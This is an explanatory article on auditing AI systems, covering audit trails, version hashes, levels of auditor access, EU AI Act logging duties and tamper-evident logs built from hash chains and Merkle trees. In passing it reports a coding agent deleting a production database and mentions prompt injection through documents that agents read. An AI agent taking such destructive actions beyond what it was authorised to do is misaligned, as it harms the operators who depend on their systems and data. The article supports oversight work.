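# Auditability of AI systems: audit trails, version records and evidence about internal state

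## What an auditor of an AI system has to work with

The auditability of an AI system is the degree to which someone other than its operator can establish what the system did, whether it has changed since an earlier examination, and what happened inside it while it ran. Most of the field's terms come from financial auditing, computer security and software engineering, and some change meaning slightly when applied to a trained model. The company that builds or runs the system initially holds nearly all the evidence, so much of the field concerns what that company records and whom it allows to examine the evidence.

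*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. It defines evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or the organisation behind it, and verification as confirming whether one specific claim is true, such as a stated figure for the computing power used in training. For example, a team that puts a thousand test questions to a model has evaluated it, but someone still has to verify that customers get the same model.

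An audit also does not hold anyone to account by itself. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) stresses that an audit produces information, which policymakers or citizens' groups then have to understand and act on.

### The model as an object

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again. A long answer takes thousands of repetitions. Picking a token usually involves chance, so the same question can get different answers.

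A model's weights are the numbers that determine which function it computes. A large model has billions of them, and training adjusts them gradually until the model predicts well. After that they stay the same until someone changes them, and they are stored on disk as ordinary but very large files. Activations are the numbers the model computes while turning a particular input into a prediction. They differ with every input and disappear within moments unless someone saves them. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Developers save many, and an auditor who gets a series of them can look for the stage at which a capability or an unwanted behavior appeared.

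An operator can keep weights for years and compare them byte for byte with another copy, but it would normally have to recompute activations from the same weights and input. If the model version has been deleted or the transcript is missing, the evidence about internal state is usually lost too.

### What surrounds the model

Customers almost never interact with a model's weights alone. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) illustrates how many other parts are involved with an invented case, in which a bank builds a mortgage assistant called BankGPT. The bank takes a base model from an outside provider and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on old customer-service conversations and its own mortgage policies. Engineers write prompt templates, choose the settings that control how long and how varied the answers are, connect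 the model to the product catalogue so it can look up current rates, and set up guardrails against inappropriate content. The bank then releases the assistant to some of its customers behind a feature flag, a switch that controls which users get which version. Months later, a customer complains that the assistant recommended a mortgage that the bank's underwriters found unsuitable for someone with that income.

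To investigate, the bank has to know which fine-tuned version was live in that channel at that moment, which templates and settings were active, how the flag was set, who approved the release and whether anyone pushed through an emergency fix. Ojewale and colleagues write that in many organisations these facts are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

A served system's configuration is everything that shapes its behaviour: the weights, the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before the user's input), the tools, any memory carried over from earlier sessions, the filters on inputs and outputs, the sampling settings, and the serving software and hardware. Changing any of these can change what customers see, and an edit to the system prompt leaves no trace in the weights.

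### Agents and their transcripts

An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. It reads a task, issues a command such as a file edit or a database query, receives the result, and continues. The software that runs the loop is called the harness. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, points out that anyone who tests an agent is testing the harness and the model together.

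A transcript is the record of one run: the inputs, outputs, tool calls and tool results, and the model's written reasoning where the operator keeps it. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes test campaigns at the institute that generate thousands of transcripts, each equivalent to dozens of pages of text. The usual summary is a pass rate, which loses most of this information. In a flight-booking test described by Anthropic, an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.5, found a loophole in the booking policy and a better solution for the user than the test allowed for. The test scored the run as a fail, which would have misled anyone who saw only the score.

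An auditor needs both the full transcript of an agent's run and evidence of what Anthropic's guide calls the outcome. An agent may end its run by saying that it booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

Chance makes any single run hard to interpret. According to the guide, an agent that succeeds at a task 75 per cent of the time has only about a 42 per cent chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.75 cubed). An auditor who sees the agent pass one day and fail the next has therefore learned very little about whether anyone altered it in between.

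Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer or action. This text is part of the model's output, generated token by token in the same loop that produces the answer, although Brundage and colleagues list it alongside activations in their inventory of model internals. Researchers have to find out by experiment how closely the text matches the computation behind the answer.

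### Hashes, and two senses of integrity

Two people who each hold a copy of a huge file can check whether the copies match by comparing hashes, which is faster than comparing the files line by line. A hash is a short, fixed-length value computed from the whole file. The hash function SHA-224 produces a string of 56 characters whether the input is a sentence or a set of model weights. For the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", the string begins 730e109b. Adding a full stop to the end of the sentence flips about half of the underlying bits, and the string then begins 619cba8e.

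A hash is useful as evidence when nobody knows a practical way to construct two different inputs that share it. NIST, the US standards institute, makes this a condition for calling a hash function secure. Some older functions no longer meet it. CS 161's *Cryptographic Hashes*, course notes from Berkeley, lists MD5 and SHA-1 as broken, so a record that relies on either is weak against a deliberate forger. The notes also explain that comparing the hash of downloaded software with the published one is informative only if the published hash is genuine. An attacker who can replace both the software and the published hash can make them match.

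A hash also cannot show how much a model has changed. Changing the last decimal place of one weight alters the hash as thoroughly as swapping in a different model, so the auditor cannot tell which happened. A match covers only the bytes that were hashed, so a match on the weights does not show whether the system prompt has changed.

The term "integrity" applies to both records and systems. NIST defines data as having integrity when it "has been modified only in a specified and authorized manner". Its stricter definition of *system integrity* requires a system to perform its intended function unimpaired, free from unauthorised manipulation, whether deliberate or accidental. For a language model, an auditor can test for unauthorised changes against records, but it is hard to check whether the model performs its intended function because no document specifies that function precisely enough.

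An AI system can lose integrity while its record keeps it, as when an engineer at the bank rewrites BankGPT's system prompt without permission and the log records the edit accurately. The reverse happens if someone deletes a week of log entries but leaves the assistant unchanged. A system that nobody has altered can still behave badly if its weights were already faulty when training ended.

Continuity is the separate question of whether a later system counts as the same one for a stated purpose. If the bank's risk committee approves a new fine-tuned version and everyone logs the change properly, integrity is intact, but the test results from last spring may no longer apply. Brundage and colleagues think an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks for reasons like this.

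### Why ordinary software is easier to audit

A conventional program has source code, which a competent reader can follow. If a mortgage calculator rejects applicants below a certain income, some line of its code compares the applicant's income with that threshold. Auditors can also confirm that the code they read matches the program that runs, if the build (the process that turns source code into a runnable program) is reproducible. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies of the result. People check that the copies are identical by comparing their hashes.

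This is now routine on a large scale. In May 2026 the release team of Debian, a widely used free operating system, announced that its software had begun to block new packages that fail the test and existing packages that used to pass but no longer do (*bits from the release team*, 2026). Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reported that 23,728 packages, over 98 per cent, already rebuilt identically. When a package passes, a reviewer's reading of its source code applies to the program that people install, though the code may still contain bugs or planted flaws that the reviewer missed.

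A trained model does not fit this arrangement, for two reasons. First, its behaviour comes from its weights, which are numbers, and no line among them corresponds to a rule about income. The nearest thing to source code is the training data together with the training program, but reading those would not reveal what the model had learned either. Second, the model is hard to rebuild, because repeating a large training run is very expensive and small differences in the order of arithmetic or in random choices will generally lead to different weights. An auditor can still use hashes, as with ordinary software, to establish with near certainty that two sets of weights are identical, but a match reveals hardly anything about what the weights do.

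### Three kinds of evidence, two questions

Brundage and colleagues list more than thirty kinds of material that a company might open to an auditor, including board minutes and casual conversations with staff. The materials about the system itself can be grouped by what they are evidence of. Transcripts, system logs and the traces that actions leave in databases record what the system did. Hashes of weights, saved prompts and settings, checkpoint histories and release approvals document its versions and configuration. Activations, and what researchers can infer from them, are evidence about its internal state. Whether the chain of thought also counts as such evidence is disputed.

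Auditors want this material to answer two questions, whether this is the same, unaltered system and what is going on inside it. Records of what the system was help mainly with the first question, and evidence about internal state helps with the second. Records of what the system did help with both, since an auditor can check whether a given configuration would have produced a recorded output and can study the output for signs of how the model arrived at it.

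Answering one question does not answer the other. The bank may prove that BankGPT's weights are exactly those its committee approved but still be unable to explain the mortgage recommendation. A researcher may have an excellent account of the internals of a checkpoint in a laboratory and no proof that any customer has ever used it. The second gap gets less attention, I suspect because interpretability is the more interesting problem, but findings about a model's internals are of little use to the public without a record linking them to the system in service.

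### How much the auditor can see

What an auditor can find out depends on their access to the system. The standard terms for levels of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) adapted them to AI and added a category for material outside the model.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
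| Black-box | Sends inputs and sees outputs | Test sets, hand-made attacks |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities or certain activations | Attacks that use the probabilities as a guide |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients (how the output would shift if a number inside shifted slightly), plus freedom to fine-tune | Stronger automated attacks, study of internal mechanisms, searches for dormant capabilities |
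| Outside-the-box | Code, documentation, training data, deployment details, internal test results | Tracing a fault to the data or to a decision, designing better-aimed tests |

Definitions of white-box access differ. Brundage and colleagues include training data, whereas Casper and colleagues class it as "outside-the-box" access, so an audit report that claims only "white-box access" leaves unclear whether the auditors had the training data. Casper and colleagues also describe an arrangement in which auditors can run any analysis on the weights but cannot copy them, which partly answers the usual objection about trade secrets.

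The case for black-box testing is stronger than its reputation suggests. Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that it should be the minimum for any audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under examination. They also say the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. That seems too strong, since it holds only if the auditor's queries reach the same configuration as everyone else's and the model behaves the same way under test as in ordinary use.

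Casper and colleagues raise other difficulties. There are far too many possible inputs to try, so testers have to guess which ones matter, and they miss rare failures. An auditor who receives a refusal cannot tell whether it came from the model or a filter. A developer who knows the tests can fix the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying fault, and a system can pass simple statistical checks for discrimination while its internal reasoning stays biased. Casper and colleagues compare auditing through queries alone to judging software without reading or modifying its source code. The comparison is reasonable, but it somewhat overstates the benefit of white-box access, because auditors can inspect a model's weights but can hardly read them as they would source code. The paper concludes that auditors should always disclose what access they had, since a clean result based only on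 queries is much weaker evidence than the same result from an auditor who could also examine the model's internals.

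## What an audit trail has to record

A year after a release, an auditor can still examine the model's weights if the operator kept a copy. It is much harder to find out who approved the release, or which prompt template was live on a particular afternoon, unless someone wrote it down at the time. An audit trail records these facts. Ojewale and colleagues define it as a chronological, tamper-evident record of the events in a system's life and the decisions people made about it. It links the technical history (data versions, configurations, test results) to the people and rules behind it (owners, approvals, waivers, limits on use), so that a reader can reconstruct what changed, when, and who authorised it.

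"Tamper-evident" means later edits to the entries leave traces, usually because each entry contains a hash of the one before. The definition also requires a link between technical events and human decisions, which is less familiar. Companies that build AI systems already keep plenty of records, but those records usually lack this link.

A model card is a short document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, test results and limits at release. Staff usually compile it by hand from internal notes, and it describes a single moment, so it cannot show what the operator changed later. Experiment trackers, which engineers use to log training runs, do keep a history, often including individual settings and code versions. But they serve developers, and they often leave out who approved a change, on what conditions and why.

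Monitoring dashboards are the tools most similar to an audit trail. They display an agent's prompts, tool calls and errors, which is close to what an investigator would want. But as Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner explain in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), the operator can edit the underlying logs, and the same party produces and reads them. This suits an engineer who is fixing a bug, but it makes the logs weak evidence in a dispute with a customer, because the operator may have a reason to alter them.

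A company can keep these tools and still have an audit trail. In Ojewale and colleagues' design, small pieces of software attached to the training, release and serving tools copy each relevant event into one shared log. Every entry has a time, an actor, an event type and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. The identifiers are essential because if the training and serving teams use different names for one model, an investigator with perfect records from both may not know that they describe the same model.

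### From training data to daily operation

For an organisation that trains its own base model, the trail begins with where each part of the training data came from, how the developer collected and filtered it, what the licence allows, and which version of the dataset went into training. Each released checkpoint then needs an entry that links it to the tests that justified its release and to its training configuration, in enough detail for someone to repeat the run. The developers of OLMo, an open model, already publish much of this in a report. Ojewale and colleagues want the same facts as machine-readable entries, which companies that later use the model could cite in their own trails.

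Most organisations start from someone else's model, so they inherit its limitations and take on dependencies that can change later. The audit trail entry should therefore give the exact version, how the buyer obtained it (through an online service or as a file), the licence, the provider's documentation that the buyer relied on, the intended and excluded uses, and the team that answers for the result. The version can be the hardest of these to establish. Developers revise frontier models without publishing a schedule in advance, as Percy and d'Avila Garcez note in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), so a buyer that records only the product's name may be unable to say later which model it was using.

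If the organisation fine-tunes the model, the trail should link that run to a specific version of the dataset and to the permission to use it. If people ranked or corrected the model's answers, the trail should also record where those judgements came from and which later training runs used them. Many teams leave the weights unchanged and adapt the model through its prompt, its tools, its filters or the documents it can search. Ojewale and colleagues treat each of these as a versioned item, so that every edit has a recorded author and time. Teams are probably most likely to neglect this part of the trail, since rewording a prompt takes a minute and feels like routine editing.

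Besides scores, evaluation entries should record which test sets and versions the team used, what the tests covered, and which limitations the team knew about when it signed off. A later reviewer can then distinguish a risk that nobody tested for from one that somebody saw and accepted.

At release, the trail should show who authorised the system, for what use and on what conditions. A separate deployment entry records where and when the approved version was deployed, with the prompt, settings, tools and filters in force there. It also lists who can modify the system or roll it back. Ojewale and colleagues ask for enough detail to identify when a change in configuration might explain a change in results, but not for every low-level setting. That is sensible, but someone has to judge which settings matter before anything has gone wrong.

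Once the system is in use, the trail also records periodic checks, signs of drift, filter activations and incidents. For an incident, it should show when someone noticed the problem, who took it on, what evidence they looked at and what they decided. Each later update needs its own reason, test results and approval.

The trail should also record what people do with the outputs. Ojewale and colleagues illustrate this with an invented hospital assistant, NoteAssist, which drafts summaries of patients' visits for clinicians to check. After some months, the hospital notices delays in following up abnormal test results. Investigators need to know how often clinicians accepted a draft with few or no edits. They could not learn this from a log of the model's activity alone.

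### Why approvals and waivers get their own entries

An entry that records only technical details cannot show whether anyone authorised the change. A log line recording a new prompt template at 14:02 looks the same whether a risk committee approved the edit or an engineer made it alone.

Ojewale and colleagues record human decisions in separate entries. An approval permits something, such as the use of a dataset or a wider rollout. A waiver permits a departure from the normal controls, for a set time or within a set scope. An attestation is a formal statement, for example that a licence covers the intended use. (The term has a different meaning in hardware security.) Each entry records who made the decision and why, the models or deployments it covers, any conditions, and references to supporting documents.

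When an audit trail records approvals, waivers and deployments as separate entries, software can do some of the checking. If a company requires approval before every deployment, a program can flag any release that lacks one. If a waiver allowed an untested fix for two weeks, an investigator can see whether the fix was still running in week five. When approvals exist only in email, it is hard to tell an approval that was never given from one that nobody can find.

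Records of who approved a decision are only as reliable as the procedure for collecting them. Ojewale and colleagues' demonstration software only prompts for the decision's owner and rationale. Bindschaedler and colleagues want a cryptographic signature or token that binds the approver's identity to the action, which is stronger evidence of who decided. Neither method can show whether the approver read the test results before approving.

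### What to record when an agent acts

An agent can take thousands of actions in one run, and the harm often comes from their sequence. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose recording each action as a structured entry with eight fields. One of their motivating cases is a coding agent that deletes a production database, as an agent from the software company Replit did in 2025.

The first field, *intent*, records the tool the model proposed to use and its arguments. *Policy evaluation* records the automatic rules that checked the proposal, the version in force and their verdict (allow, deny or escalate to a person). *Human approval* records whether someone authorised the action, who did so and when, and the wording of the request they saw. The wording matters because someone who agreed to "clear old test data" did not agree to delete customer records. *Execution* records the exact command sent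 to the tool. *Effects* records what changed as a result or the error that came back, not the agent's own description of what happened.

The other three fields describe the circumstances of the action. *Context provenance* lists the documents and earlier tool results the agent used, with hashes of the retrieved content, and records whether the action ran in a development, staging or production environment. In the database case, this field would show that the agent was working on the live system. It would also help trace a prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document that the agent reads. *Code provenance* holds hashes of the agent's software, its tool connections and any add-ons. *Delegation provenance* applies when one agent asks another to act. It identifies the requesting agent, links to the matching entry in that agent's log and records how much authority that agent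 passed on.

An audit trail should record the proposal, the command and the effect separately, because differences between them help to locate a fault. If the model proposed a harmless command and a harmful one ran, investigators should examine the software that turned the proposal into the command. If the harmful command matches the proposal and the rules allowed it, they should look at the rules and at whoever approved the action.

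Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the format on simulated incidents. A text search of ordinary logs for the relevant safety check returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a lookup in the structured fields returned only the correct one. A text search for the relevant delegation returned 13 matches, again with one correct. The comparison somewhat favors the format, because the researchers planted the failures, wrote the queries and compared their system with plain logs rather than a mature audit product. They also replayed five real runs of a coding agent, mainly to measure the overhead of recording. Those runs contained 38 events but no approvals or delegations, so two of the eight fields have been tested only on synthetic data. The format deliberately leaves out the model's written reasoning.

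### The mortgage complaint

With the audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose, bank investigators looking into a months-old complaint about BankGPT's mortgage recommendation can filter the log by deployment and date and work through their questions.

| Question | Entry that answers it |
|---|---|
| Which fine-tuned version was answering in this channel at the time? | The last deployment entry before the conversation, with the model's identifier |
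| Which customers had access to the assistant then? | The rollout entry for the feature flag |
| Which prompt template and settings applied, and how was the assistant connected to the product catalogue? | The last serving-configuration entry |
| What did the bank fine-tune the model on, and who allowed it? | The dataset and fine-tuning entries, and the approval of the dataset |
| Had anyone tested it for unsuitable recommendations? | The evaluation entry, with its test sets and known limits |
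| Who released it, and for which uses? | The approval entry, with its conditions |
| Did anyone push through an emergency fix? | A configuration or deployment entry, with a waiver or with no decision attached |
| Did a filter step in? | A guardrail entry, if there is one |

These answers may settle the compliance question. Suppose the approval allowed the assistant to explain products but not recommend them, and a later template removed that restriction without new approval. The bank would then know that its controls had failed, and roughly when.

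Even with an audit trail, the bank would not know why the model recommended that mortgage to that customer. Ojewale and colleagues concede that a trail gives the order of events without a causal explanation. If the template changed on Monday and the bad advice came on Tuesday, the new template may be the cause. To test this, the bank would have to ask the assistant the same question many times under each template, because its answers vary by chance. The trail makes this test possible by preserving both configurations, but the result might not show what in the model produced the answer.

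The log also cannot show whether the customer described their income correctly, whether the underwriters were right about the mortgage, or how carefully the committee weighed the risks before approving the release. The serving-configuration entry shows that the assistant could look up interest rates, but not which rates it found that day, unless the bank also kept versions of the catalogue. Bindschaedler and colleagues' context field would help record those rates.

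The log may not contain the text of the advice. Ojewale and colleagues' demonstration software stores hashes of each request and response, plus an optional short preview that the operator can redact. If the customer saved the exact text, the bank can hash that copy and check whether it matches the stored hash. Otherwise the bank needs another log that contains the full conversation, so it matters which records the law requires it to keep.

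### Legal duties and official guidance

The main legal text in Europe is Article 12 of the EU's AI Act. In the wording that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* reproduces, high-risk systems must technically allow for the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The logs have to cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and events that help providers and deployers to monitor the system. (The provider is the company that develops a system or has one developed and offers it under its own name; the deployer is the organisation that uses it.)

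Article 12 lists specific fields for only one type of high-risk system, remote biometric identification. The log must show the start and end of each use, the reference database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* explains that the provider has to work out what to log from the system's purpose and its own risk assessment. The company under examination therefore largely chooses what the evidence will contain. Article 12 also does not mention approvals or waivers, so a log could comply without recording who authorised a change.

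According to datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, providers must explain to deployers how to collect, store and interpret the logs, and must give the authorities access to them on request.

These obligations do not yet apply to high-risk systems. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but days before that date the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Lawmakers cited late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up the responsible authorities. European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, has been published and the rest are still in development.

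BankGPT may or may not count as high-risk. National Law Review lists credit assessment among the Annex III uses. An assistant that only explained mortgage products would probably fall outside that category, but BankGPT also estimates what customers can afford, which makes it more likely to qualify, although human loan officers make the lending decisions.

A system already on the market when the rules take effect can remain exempt from the full obligations until its design changes significantly. To rely on this exemption, a provider would presumably have to show that it has made no such change. If the system depends on prompts, filters and a supplier's model, the provider could hardly show this without the kind of version history that an audit trail contains.

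Another gap concerns agents that people run on their own computers. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, objects that Article 12 assumes a central provider who controls the log, whereas a home user is provider, deployer and overseer at once. Zhang proposes software that keeps a verifiable log on the user's own machine, and says this would let individuals comply with Article 12 themselves. But the Article covers only high-risk systems, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so many home users would have no obligation to meet. For most of them, the case for keeping such a log depends on whether they would find it useful.

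Official guidance on agents is more detailed but not binding. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on managing the risks of agents. Auditability is one of the report's ten principles: authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during a run and afterwards. Developers should build logging that captures inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs and outcomes. The logging should also capture the agent's reasoning, which Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude. Developers should also give users a way to inspect what an agent did on their behalf. Deployers should protect the log against tampering and set up alerts on it. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them is responsible for keeping their trails consistent.

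In the EU, Article 12 requires automatic recording but not tamper evidence, and Bindschaedler and colleagues likewise note that it prescribes no cryptographic protection for the log. The companion report therefore overstates the EU's requirements when it describes regulators as converging on trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and comprehensive.

### How long to keep the record, and how much of it

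The AI Act's *Article 26*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 19 places a parallel duty on providers. A mortgage can run for decades, so a bank that deleted its logs at the earliest permitted date could easily have none left when a complaint like the BankGPT customer's arrived. Banks may have to keep them longer in practice, because Article 19, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers that are financial institutions to keep the logs as part of their documentation under financial services law.

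Data protection law, however, limits what companies can keep in an audit trail. The conversations most useful to an investigator contain customers' incomes, debts and family circumstances, and European law generally forbids companies to keep personal data longer than they need it. The amended AI Act confirms that this law applies to data that companies process to comply with the Act. Ojewale and colleagues advise operators to log as little personal content as possible, to prefer metadata to raw text, and to record who consults the log. They also warn that a log kept for accountability can end up being used to monitor workers or users. Their advice protects customers in general, but makes it harder for an individual customer to prove later what the assistant told them.

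Bindschaedler and colleagues try to avoid this trade-off by encrypting the sensitive content of each entry and keeping it in a separate store. The log itself holds only hashes and basic facts such as the time and the tool. Each entry has its own key, so an auditor investigating three actions out of a thousand gets three keys and cannot read the rest. This works as long as the operator cooperates and hands over only those keys. The system derives the keys for each batch of entries from one shared key, so if a court compels the operator to surrender that key, every entry in the batch becomes readable.

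In principle, an operator can erase a conversation by destroying its key, which leaves the log intact and the content unreadable. But anyone who holds the key for its batch can recompute the conversation's key, so the operator has to destroy or replace the batch key too. The batch keys are derived from a single master secret, and as long as that secret exists, someone can regenerate them. To erase one customer's conversation permanently, the operator may therefore have to re-encrypt many other people's records under new keys. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying keys satisfies the EU's data protection regulation depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether someone could still link the remaining metadata to a person.

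## How a log is made tamper-evident

A bank that keeps BankGPT's audit trail on its own computers can rewrite it, and a carefully edited log looks just like an unaltered one. Linking the entries through their hashes lets outsiders detect changes, provided a hash that depends on all the entries is stored where the bank cannot change it. *Auditable Agents* (2026) surveyed approaches to keeping records of agents and found only two with any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

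### Chaining the entries

The method started as a way to date documents. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, modeled it on the laboratory notebook. An inventor who fills numbered, sewn-in pages in order and leaves none blank cannot easily add a page later without leaving signs. For digital documents, they proposed a service that receives each document's hash and returns a signed, numbered certificate that includes data from the previous certificate. The service cannot back-date a document because other clients already hold the certificates from that earlier time, and those certificates do not contain the document's hash.

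In a tamper-evident audit log, each entry contains the hash of the previous entry. Suppose entry five in BankGPT's log records an engineer deploying a new prompt template without approval. If someone later edits entry five to show an approval, its hash changes and no longer matches the value stored in entry six.

The forger can correct entry six, but that changes its hash, so entry seven needs correcting too, and then entry eight. After three corrections the chain is consistent again. A hash chain on its own exposes a careless edit, but not one by someone who controls the whole file and rebuilds the chain. Cutting entries off the end is even easier, because the first six entries of a valid chain also form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screen for AI agents, concludes that a verifier needs the latest hash and the number of entries from an independent source.

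In Haber and Stornetta's scheme, anyone who doubted a certificate could check it against other clients' certificates, asking the next client for theirs, then the one after that. The only remaining way to cheat was to prepare a fake chain longer than even the most suspicious challenger would check.

### Hashing the entries into a tree

Checking a chain is slow. An auditor who holds only the hash of the last entry has to work through every entry between that one and the one in question. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, shortened the check with a structure that the cryptographer Ralph Merkle had used for another purpose. In a Merkle tree, the operator hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. With eight entries the tree looks like this:

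```
                     root
               /              \
          h1234                h5678
         /     \              /     \
      h12       h34        h56       h78
      / \       / \        / \       / \
    h1   h2   h3   h4    h5   h6   h7   h8
```

Here h5 is the hash of entry five, h56 is the hash of h5 and h6 joined, and so on. To prove that entry five is in the log, the operator gives the auditor the entry and the hashes h6, h78 and h1234. Cryptographers call these three hashes an inclusion proof. The auditor hashes the entry to get h5, combines it with h6 to get h56, combines that with h78 to get h5678, and combines h1234 with that to get the root. If the result equals the root the auditor already holds, entry five was in the log in exactly this wording. The auditor does not need to read the other seven entries, which may concern other customers.

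If someone has edited entry five, the auditor computes a different h5, and therefore a different h56, h5678 and root, so the comparison fails. To get back to the old root by supplying false values for the other three hashes, the operator would have to find two different inputs with the same hash, which a sound hash function makes impractical.

Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. The proof for a log of n entries needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up, which is 7 for 100 entries and 20 for a million. Zhang measured 7 hashes at 100 entries and 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, at 10,000. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach compared a hash chain with their tree on a log of 80 million events. The chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that one event was present, while the tree needed about 3 kilobytes.

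### Publishing the root

An agent's log keeps growing, so an operator can close a tree after every batch of entries and chain the roots. Bindschaedler and colleagues do this in their Flight Recorder with the formula

R_t = H(M_t || R_(t-1))

H is the hash function, M_t is the Merkle root of batch t, the two bars mean that the values are joined end to end, and R_(t-1) is the value from the previous batch. The first batch uses a string of zeros in place of R_(t-1). If the eight entries above are batch t, the auditor recomputes M_t starting from entry five, joins it to R_(t-1), hashes the result and compares it with R_t. If the operator deletes a whole batch, the recomputed value for the next batch no longer matches the recorded one.

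The operator then publishes R_t in a place where the operator cannot alter it, a step called anchoring. Bayer and colleagues suggested newspaper advertisements, which libraries would keep on microfilm in many places. A published root fixes the content of every batch up to that point, and because it is only a short string of characters, the log's contents stay private.

Crosby and Wallach instead let a single tree grow and have the operator prove that each new version extends the old one. If an auditor kept the root after four entries (h1234) and later receives the root for eight, the operator only has to supply h5678. The auditor combines h1234 with h5678 and checks that the result matches the new root, which shows that the first four entries are unchanged. *RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies nearly the same tree for Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for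 the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Before hashing, this version puts one byte in front of each entry and a different byte in front of each pair, so that nobody can pass off a point inside the tree as an entry.

All these schemes depend on somebody checking. Crosby and Wallach assume at least one incorruptible auditor, and they point out that an operator who knows nobody will ever audit a given root can tamper with whatever that root covers.

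### Forked histories

An operator can also keep two logs. It might show the regulator one in which the engineer acted alone, and the customer's lawyer another in which a committee approved the template. Each log is consistent with its own root, so nobody who sees only one can find anything wrong. This is called a forked history, equivocation, or a split view.

An operator can show different versions of a log to different people. Proofs that the log has only grown do not reveal this, because each person checks the log only against what they saw before. Laurie and colleagues accept that clients of a misbehaving log can receive inconsistent views, and that users therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party. To detect such a fork, people have to compare the roots they hold over a channel that the operator does not control. *Fortress* (2026) describes this difficulty for messaging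 services, whose users would have to compare what they have seen through the server they want to check.

Comparing roots is also not always enough. In *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, Treitz (2026) used an automated prover to work out when the system can identify everyone responsible for a false certificate. The basic system can do this only if the log is honest. Having clients exchange roots does not remove that assumption, but an addition that Google built for its Chrome browser can remove it. When a log accepts a certificate, it issues a signed promise to include it. Chrome users who opt in send some of these promises to a monitor run by Google, which checks whether the log kept them. None of the browsers Treitz examined checks inclusion itself, partly because asking a log about a certificate reveals which site the user is visiting. An AI company could similarly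 give customers a signed receipt for each logged conversation, and customers could pass these receipts to a checker of their choice.

Chatbot histories need more care because they can branch legitimately. A user who edits an earlier prompt or asks for another answer creates a second version of the conversation, and a verifier has to distinguish this from a fork the server created. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which each branch is a hash chain of questions and answers. The branches of a conversation feed into one root, and the conversations feed into a root for the whole account, which both the user and the server sign. The user's devices exchange these signed roots over encrypted channels. If the server has shown two devices different histories, the roots it signed are evidence that it did so. The prototype added about 0.9 per cent to the storage needed for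 21 kilobytes of text.

### What the Flight Recorder tests measured

Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder links its structured entries in a chain and, in the main tests, completes a Merkle tree after every hundred entries. It publishes the chained root on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers copy and extend under shared rules. The researchers started with plain logging and added the layers one at a time to see what each contributes.

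They tampered with a log of 10,000 simulated events at ten positions, including the last two. For the fork test, they recorded a second version of the history with a separate recorder and compared that version's batches with the published roots of the original. The table gives the share of attacks that the verifier detected.

| Attack | Plain or structured log | With hash chain | With Merkle trees added | With roots published |
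|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forking the history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The verifier raised no false alarms. With the chain alone, it missed edits to the last entry and deletions of it, because no later entry held its hash. With the Merkle trees, the verifier caught these changes because the recorder had already stored the last entry's hash when it closed the batch.

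The middle columns somewhat overstate how well the system detects tampering. The chain failed to detect only an edit to the last entry, so the simulated attacker evidently changed one place and left the rest of the log alone. An intruder with full control of the machine could rebuild everything after the edit. At the recorder's speed of about 48 microseconds per entry, rebuilding all 10,000 entries would take about half a second. To detect this, the verifier needs the published roots or a copy of the log on another machine.

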